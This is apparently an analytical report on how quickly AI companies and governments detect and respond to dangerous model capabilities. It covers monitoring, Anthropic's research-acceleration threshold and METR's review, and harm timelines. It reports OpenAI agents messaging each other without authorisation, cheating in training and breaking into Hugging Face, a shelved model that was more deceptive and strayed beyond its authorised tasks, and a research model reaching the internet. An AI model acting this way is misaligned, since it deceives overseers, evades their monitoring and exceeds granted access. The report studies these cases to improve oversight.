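This kind of monitoring is therefore poorly suited to rare events, and many of the worst events are rare. Very few people want to start an epidemic, for example. A company could make its classifier more sensitive to requests that would help someone start one, and it can block answers automatically without waiting for people to read them. But a more sensitive classifier also blocks more requests from legitimate biologists, so the company has to decide how many of those it will accept blocking for each dangerous request it stops.

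### Where nobody is watching

Companies often monitor their own use of a model less closely than they monitor customers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most its models could do. After the incident, it ran its production review system on some of the agents' records and found that the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. OpenAI could have caught those actions with the monitor it already had, if it had used it and somebody had taken the flags seriously.

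When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that unauthorised communication between agents and complex forms of cheating had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A rising rate like this can be measured before an attack and could give weeks of warning. But by the time of the review, OpenAI knew what it was looking for and had improved its monitor specifically to find that behaviour. A monitor designed in April would probably have found less.

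Both companies now say they want to monitor their internal work more closely. OpenAI is putting much more computing power into reviewing models' written reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. Anthropic aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for misconduct by people or models. These plans could close much of the gap if the companies carry them out. But Anthropic's plan is a public goal rather than a firm commitment, and neither plan alone would have got the late-May sighting to the right people.

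Downloaded models are harder to monitor because the developer receives no conversations, agent records or flags when people run open weights on their own computers. A company that hosts the model for others could keep records, but many legitimate users, including METR, would prefer that it didn't.

That leaves outside reports, which mostly reveal harm. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its agents' hacking abilities soon. If someone used a downloaded model for a similar attack, the victim might notice the break-in as quickly as Hugging Face did, but no AI company would have records to compare with the victim's.

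## From finding to action: how fast companies and governments respond

A finding has no effect until someone decides how to respond and carries out that decision. Carrying it out can take less than a minute, but getting the legal power to decide has taken more than five years.

### From 35 seconds to five years

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure doesn't include the time it takes to decide to give the order. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took 22 days to get from the June alert to the start of the shutdown, and a faster system would have saved almost none of that time.

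| Response | When | Did the power to act already exist? | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops a job's output | Up to 35 seconds after the order | Yes | One company |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Yes | One company |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026, before a planned October release | Yes | One company |
| US Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Yes, under export law, though its reach is open to dispute | One department |
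| US rule on reporting large training runs | October 2023 to January 2025, never finished | Yes, but a lasting rule needed public comment | One department, until a new president cancelled the policy |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | No | The Commission, the European Parliament and the member states |

The length of a pause doesn't measure how quickly a company responded. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A pause in September lasted 11 days and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

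OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so the public never had access to it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost the company some weeks of sales.

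Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Anthropic withdrew the models, which were already in use, and restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Ordinary American rulemaking is much slower. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to the important ones in a final rule and waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. After President Biden's order of October 2023, the Commerce Department took 317 days to propose a rule that would have put companies' reports of large training runs on a quarterly schedule. It collected comments for a month but hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

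The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. That draft, published 19 months before ChatGPT came out, had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, 1,929 days after the proposal. GPT-4, which came out while Parliament was still working on its position, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. By the time the Commission could enforce the duties, the best models' horizons were too long for METR to measure reliably.

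Amendments in 2026 left that date alone but delayed other parts of the Act. They moved the main duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendments grew out of the Digital Omnibus, a deregulatory package that *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes as a response to geopolitical competition.

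### Who can act, and on what evidence

OpenAI can stop a training run quickly because it controls the computers and needs nobody's permission. The Commerce Department could act in June because Congress had given it powers over exports years earlier. The EU had to create its power first, and many governments argued over the wording.

But the EU only has to do that once. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The five years are therefore a good guide to how fast the EU would react to a danger that the Act doesn't cover, but not to how fast it would react to the next dangerous model.

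It is unclear whether Europe will use its new powers quickly. In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts, who broadly agreed that practical enforcement would matter more than technical detail in keeping AI rules up to date. Hardly any of them came from industry, so the survey better reflects what policymakers and academics think than what companies would do.

An organisation with the power and the will to act can still lose weeks arguing about what a finding means. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without much delay because it already had standards for alignment tests and a planned release to hold back. In the Hugging Face case, staff saw agents leaving each other messages, but nobody had agreed beforehand that this was a reason to stop. The company has since begun to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.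 The evaluation in the summer carried on despite an unclear result, but under the new rule such a result would hold the model back.

The evidence needed for a response should depend on what a mistake would cost. At the earlier rental price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for an hour costs $200,000. Suppose only one alert in a hundred is real. Stopping for an hour to investigate is still worthwhile if a real alert would otherwise lead to more than $20 million of damage. Stopping the same chips for 11 days costs about $53 million, so at the same odds, the damage prevented when an alert is real would have to exceed $5 billion. A company could sensibly agree in advance to make short stops on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for long ones.

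### The price of a fast order

The June order was quick partly because the Commerce Department didn't have to explain it. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the national security concerns behind it as "undefined". Unless the government says what the danger was, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic used those 19 days to fix a serious problem or lost them to a false alarm.

Export law was also poorly suited to the problem. It treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is presumably why the order was about nationality. But an AI company knows many of its customers only by an email address and a payment card. That may explain why an order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw the models.

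Whether anything was exported is also debatable, because people who use a model online send it questions and receive answers but never get the weights. A company would struggle to test this quickly in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual public comment and from much of the ordinary judicial review of government agencies. These exemptions help the government impose export controls quickly, but they also make mistakes harder to correct.

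Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's approach as licensing in practice. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After what happened to Anthropic, developers may not feel free to refuse future requests.

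In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There can be good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous ability secret. But other developers can't test for the ability unless they know which one alarmed the government, so the secrecy slows the response to the next model.

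### The test for "dramatic acceleration"

A threshold that a company publishes in advance avoids some of these problems, because outsiders can check whether the company follows its own rule. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns AI that automates research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under the version of 8 July 2026, a model reaches this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress underwent a "dramatic acceleration".

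For that, overall capabilities must be improving at twice the earlier rate, or Anthropic must expect them to. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to its research. Progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect. Finally, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

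The earlier rate on Anthropic's own capability index was nearly 16 points a year, so a doubling would mean about 32. If progress would have slowed to 8 points a year without AI, and AI keeps it at 16, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic has not crossed its threshold. The company clarified this in July because the threshold is meant to detect research that speeds itself up, not AI that offsets a slowdown elsewhere.

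Research staff would notice a big change long before the overall rate of progress doubled. In an example from Anthropic, training compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still grows threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the old rate.

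Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. If both matter equally,

research output ∝ √(computing power for experiments × labour).

If research output grows with the square root of labour, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra starts from two to three times the output, which implies four to nine times the labour, and raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. By the same formula, researchers who work twice as fast improve their methods only 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress in Anthropic's example speeds up by 21%. A threshold based on overall progress is therefore a late sign of automation.

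How fast researchers work would give an earlier sign, but it is hard to measure. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Employees can feel much faster at their own work even while their experiments wait for chips.

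Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically stop development or deployment. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay both as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if all of them have strong ones. But in a close race with less careful companies, Anthropic mainly promises security projects, better internal records and an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on the report and any resulting plans.

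Anthropic also revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July, and says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its original 2023 policy set a numerical warning margin, a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for it to determine how large the buffer should be.

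### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first to apply the July definition. It dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says Model 2 appeared more powerful than Mythos and Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly. The company had also raised its risk estimate for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

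In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was less confident of this than before. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR saw. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and quotes the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

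The difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress a year, and no existing test of AI capability is that precise. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distinction still matters because some of the policy's promises depend on whether Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. The policy sets no level of confidence for the doubling, so the company has to decide how to treat an estimate almost exactly at the threshold.

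Anthropic was still more candid about its doubts in the August report than in the previous one, from February. In a review on 8 May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its framing and small sample. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do it entirely by itself.

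### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, but it learned when each had become available to most Anthropic staff, so it could place them on the same timeline as public models.

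Most of the assessment team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark estimates vary a good deal.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
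| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Treating the main interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. This estimate leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that the interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

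METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 would understate the acceleration.

Mowshowitz says that, from public models alone, one could argue that capabilities stepped up once, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. Including unreleased internal models makes that explanation much less convincing. A regulator who saw only public releases would therefore have had good reason to doubt that progress was accelerating.

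METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. These are judgements, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Lorica also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so we can't assume that progress on messier work has doubled too.

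Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered. It said that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

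That argument has some force. If the missing pages explain how to double the pace of AI research, publishing them could help cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about. But letting a government official read them in confidence would not create that problem.

METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

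### Had the July models crossed the threshold?

METR published a separate assessment of the August report the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

Both halves of that verdict can be true, because an early warning should come before the danger. If METR is right about the risk, the warning margin worked as intended in July, and the problem was that nobody could say for certain whether the warning should have been triggered.

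Anthropic's position moved closer to METR's during the autumn. The company first filed papers for its share offering on 26 October (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO*). According to Cotra, it told investors in those papers that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is a stronger public statement than "not yet", but it was not an admission that Anthropic had met the threshold, since companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might happen.

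Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it remained so fast, and in her reading the policy requires little else. Cotra works at METR, but she was giving her own opinion, took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A reasonable objection is that the baselines differ. Anthropic's test uses the fastest extended rate of earlier progress, while METR's main comparison covers the 19 months up to October 2025, a period METR warned may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than the average over those months, a 1.9-fold acceleration shrinks to about 1.6-fold, well short of a doubling.

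On the other hand, the test is also met if Anthropic only expects a doubling, and automation need only be a plausible cause, which is a lower standard than proof. By November, the case that Anthropic had reached the threshold looked somewhat stronger than the case that it hadn't. For July, the public evidence supports little more than METR's judgment of "plausible."

### 113 days

The public learned METR's view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the July date METR uses to identify them. Some of the models may have been in use before that July date, so the delay could be longer.

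| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | The current definition of the threshold takes effect | −7 |
| 15 July | Date of the models that METR later judges | 0 |
| 12 August | METR begins work at Anthropic | 28 |
| 14 August | Axios reports on the Risk Report | 30 |
| 20 October | METR publishes a review of the report's section on misalignment | 97 |
| 29 October | METR finishes its work at Anthropic | 106 |
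| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the section on automated research | 113 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay, a release pause and a waiting period | 138 |

Waiting took 28 of the 113 days, measuring took 78 and reporting took 7. On the trend since 2023, the best time horizon doubles every 131 days, so it would grow by about 80% in 113 days. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in about seven and a half months. The verdict may have been accurate for July's models, but by then the company was far ahead of them.

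A less ambitious review was not much faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR published it 67 days after Axios' story about the report, compared with 83 days for the review of automated research. Anthropic's policy calls for a faster process when an outside review is compulsory. Reviewers should get the report within a week of its submission to the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it.

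Anthropic's leaders had the private estimate by mid-August, so they didn't have to wait 113 days. They could have treated "just below two" as close enough and acted as though the company had crossed the threshold. The delay mainly affected legislators, other developers and the public, who for most of that time had only the "not yet" statement and couldn't tell how close the estimate was.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz dates to about six weeks before his article of 9 November, might have given a careful reader a hint. It already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But that estimate came from the developer, and 1.5 is far enough below two that it would hardly have prompted a government to act.

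### The decisions of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued in the meantime. The announcement came 25 days after METR's assessment, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it should not be counted as the end of the loop that began in July.

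The delay is also surprising because a month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the share-offering papers that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The six-week delay is modest, but Anthropic chose it without waiting for its competitors.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no end date, so its length depends on how the company judges its own filters. It also doesn't address the risks from Anthropic's internal use of the models.

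The third measure does apply inside the company. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into improving capabilities. That is long enough for METR's time-horizon evaluations, which usually take one to two weeks, but much shorter than the 78 days METR spent finding out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

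## How soon after a jump harm can arrive

The public waited 113 days for METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models. That is far too long if a new ability does harm within a week, but it may be acceptable if the harm takes two years to occur. The argument's last two premises are that harm comes before the response and that nobody can undo it. To test them, we have to look at how particular harms happen.

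### From access to damage

The time to harm has four parts:

time to harm = access + learning + act + damage.

After a jump, someone gets access to the model, learns to use it for a harmful purpose, and carries out the act. The damage may follow within minutes, as when malicious software shuts down a hospital's computers, or after days, as when an infection makes people ill.

Some of these steps are easier to stop or reverse than others. A company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but it can't make users forget what they have learned or delete the answers they have saved. Police or an automatic filter may interrupt the act. A bank can refund stolen money and a company can restore its files from a backup, but deaths are irreversible.

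A response within the time to harm can therefore still be too late. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to get access, 30 to learn, 50 to carry out the act and 10 more before serious damage occurs, so the time to harm is 100 days. A company that closes the attacker's account on day 60 acts 40 days before the damage, but the attacker had already learned everything necessary by day 40. The company has to close the account before the learning ends, though it can fix the targeted software any time before the attack.

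When a model acts without a human attacker, access and learning can take almost no time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three days after setting up their new message board.

### Software attacks

Attackers who use software need no laboratory or rare materials, and they can usually try again after a failure. But defenders can use the same models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

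According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, but a count of disclosures can't prove it.

That is about 50 serious flaws a day, and they still have to be fixed once they are found. But a published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then in more danger than before.

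In October, word of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, leaked before the fix was ready. The flaws could let an outsider run commands on a server without a password. The Next Web reports that security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Security researchers record the first attempted attacks | 4 days before |
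| 20 October, 21:57 UTC | A suspicious request reaches decoy servers run by the security company OffSeq | About 16 hours before |
| 21 October | PHP's maintainers release the fix | 0 |
| 21 October, 16:21 UTC | A second type of attack reaches OffSeq's decoys | 2 to 3 hours after |
| By 26 October | Attacks succeed against another researcher's decoys | 5 days after |
| 28 October | Cybernews reports break-ins at real organisations | 7 days after |

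In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) gives the date of the earliest attempts and adds that mass activity began soon after the fix. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded attempts from nine internet addresses. OffSeq's decoys were too simple for any attack to succeed, so its records show how quickly attackers started trying but not how quickly they got in.

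Breaking in was harder. Around 26 October, the security specialist Adrian Sanabria wrote that the public attack programs didn't seem to work and that the flaws were very tricky to exploit. Two security firms apparently had working versions but hadn't released them. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes much the same situation.

Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and hit targets in four countries. If that account is right, serious harm came at most 11 days after the first recorded attempts. The harm was still far short of the mass attack many people had feared.

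Defenders had reacted quickly. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fix, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The question is hard to answer because a successful rush to fix servers and a false alarm would both leave few victims.

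The quick part of the response came two years after PHP's small team of maintainers learned of the bug, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). The affected versions go back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, so old routers and storage devices may be vulnerable too. An attacker needs only one vulnerable machine, and if owners fix half of the remaining ones each week, an eighth are still vulnerable after three weeks.

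The PHP dates measure how long attackers took to act after they learned of a flaw, not after a model became able to find it. Mythos Preview could find serious flaws by itself in April, more than six months before the October break-ins, and nothing in these accounts shows that the attackers used AI. For software attacks, the third premise therefore holds only for slow defenders. The fourth is partly true, because owners can rebuild a server but can't take back a secret that somebody has copied.

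### Biological weapons

A biological attack takes much longer to prepare because a model can't do the laboratory work. Someone has to obtain materials and equipment, learn techniques that are hard to learn from written instructions, and repeat failed experiments. They also have to wait for organisms to grow, which better advice can't speed up.

The best-known example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. It began working on biological weapons in 1990. In 1993, after three years of work, its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they used a strain from an animal vaccine and apparently killed nobody.

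AI could shorten the time people need to learn and help them avoid such mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had these results before release and acted without waiting for proof, which is how monitoring should work when the harm is irreversible.

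If an attack takes a year to prepare, even a slow response might be finished before the attack. But the extra time helps only if defenders know about the preparation, and an AI company can see few signs of work in a laboratory. Closing the attacker's account also helps only while the attacker still needs the model.

Once a contagious disease is spreading, the attacker gains the advantage. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, contrast this with hacking, where attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

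Covid-19 illustrates how harm can grow faster than institutions respond. Scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January 2020, and the United States authorised its first vaccine against it on 11 December, 336 days later. Some of the delay was purely administrative. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the vaccine makers announced their trial results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' public notice. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every five days grows eightfold.

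For biological weapons, the third premise is doubtful before anyone releases a pathogen and probably true afterwards. The fourth premise is clearly true of the deaths.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with suitable hardware run it without getting access from the company. The company can't cut these users off by closing their accounts, and they can train away the model's safeguards. The important interval therefore runs from a capability's first appearance in a closed model to its first appearance in an open-weight one.

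A May 2026 study by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, which Chan and colleagues cite, put that interval at four months. METR's verdict, which came after 113 days, would have left about nine days of it.

The jump of 2024 followed a similar timetable. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. Rivals worked out how to copy the new method within a few months, and on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well.

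A jump that is hard to copy could lengthen the lag. Claude Mythos Preview scored about six months of progress above Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. On the earlier trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early August. Open models four months behind that trend would reach it in early December, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This estimate is rough because it relies on a general index, and hacking ability may spread at a different pace. Distillation could shorten the wait, and running a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper.

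A government or company can use those months to prepare, but it has to act on the model itself before publication. Afterwards, it can only protect possible targets or pursue people who misuse the model. The fourth premise is always true of the release of the weights, but whether the resulting harm is also irreversible depends on what people do with them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster research harms people indirectly, partly by making every other danger arrive sooner while laws, tests and vaccines take as long as before.

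MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate the problem. If events had moved ten times as fast, the 13-day crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

In November, Cotra explained why the pace at Anthropic, which METR thought had roughly doubled, might keep increasing. Better models speed up researchers, who then produce still better models. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) describes the possible sequence as twice the old pace, then four times, then eight.

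A hypothetical example shows why the extrapolation ends so soon. Suppose a company starts at twice its old pace, and its pace doubles each time it completes what used to be a year of progress. The first such year takes six months, the second three months, and the third six weeks. The total never reaches twelve months, however many steps we add.

The steps can't really shrink for ever. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out the delays in three feedback loops:

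| What AI improves | Main delay before the improvement feeds back |
|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading new model, but much less for gains after pretraining |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make enough of the new chips |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories |

If every step in the example needs a three-month training run, the first two steps still take six and three months, but every later step also takes three. The company then makes as much progress in the first twelve months as it used to make in three years, instead of a theoretically unlimited amount.

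That limit is of less help to monitors because long training runs can slow the acceleration while making each release a bigger jump. If research runs at eight times the old pace and a company trains one model every three months, each new model contains two years of progress at the old pace.

Another limit is computing power for experiments, since a thousand brilliant ideas are of little use to a company with enough chips to test ten. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula from economics:

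*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power, *L* is the labour of people and AI, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. Today's values of *Y*, *K* and *L* are set to 1. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so with *K* still at 1 the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). This maximum is about six times today's pace if ρ = −0.4, a value based on American manufacturing, and 32 times if ρ = −0.2. If ρ is zero, there is no maximum.

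Forethought thinks the manufacturing figure is too pessimistic for AI research. Economists estimated it from small changes in the number of workers, not from large increases in their number, speed and intelligence. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought still gives only a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

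The main question is whether small experiments can predict what will work in the largest models. In the main model of Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), labour could largely replace computing power, but it could replace hardly any when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Human labour could also become the constraint if AI can do only some parts of the research, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

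The recent evidence is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with faster researchers would buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. If so, the acceleration depends more on chips, which software can't produce. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

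Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have probably not yet reached the level that would start a self-sustaining explosion, but are getting close. If AI took over all the research and no other bottleneck appeared, the available estimates suggest that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

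Monitoring could fail long before that. Even if progress peaked at six times the old pace, which is short of an explosion, METR's 113 days would bring 22 months of progress at the old pace. The danger also doesn't depend on compounding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A simple projection with no further acceleration gave July or September 2027. A fuller model that included acceleration gave February, partly because it also started from a higher estimate of AI's present research skill.

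The fourth premise is only partly true here, because a company can slow its research later. But it can't undo a discovery, and everyone else will already have lost months they might have spent preparing.

### The case that reacting can be enough

The strongest general reason for optimism is that inventions usually change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that adoption sets the pace of AI's effects. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals, banks and governments are likely to adopt AI slowly too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

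On this view, a jump in a benchmark score does not mean a jump in harm, and society will have years to notice and correct problems. It should use that time to become more resilient, for example by improving computer security. The argument is convincing for job losses or bad medical software, because those harms require many organisations to adopt the technology.

This view assumes that harm requires adoption on that scale. Criminals don't have to go through a procurement process, and one group that adopts a new tool quickly can attack thousands of organisations that haven't. The PHP episode gives the view some support, since the flaws were hard to exploit and the feared mass attack didn't happen. Biological weapons also partly fit the view, though the delay comes from laboratory work rather than slow institutions.

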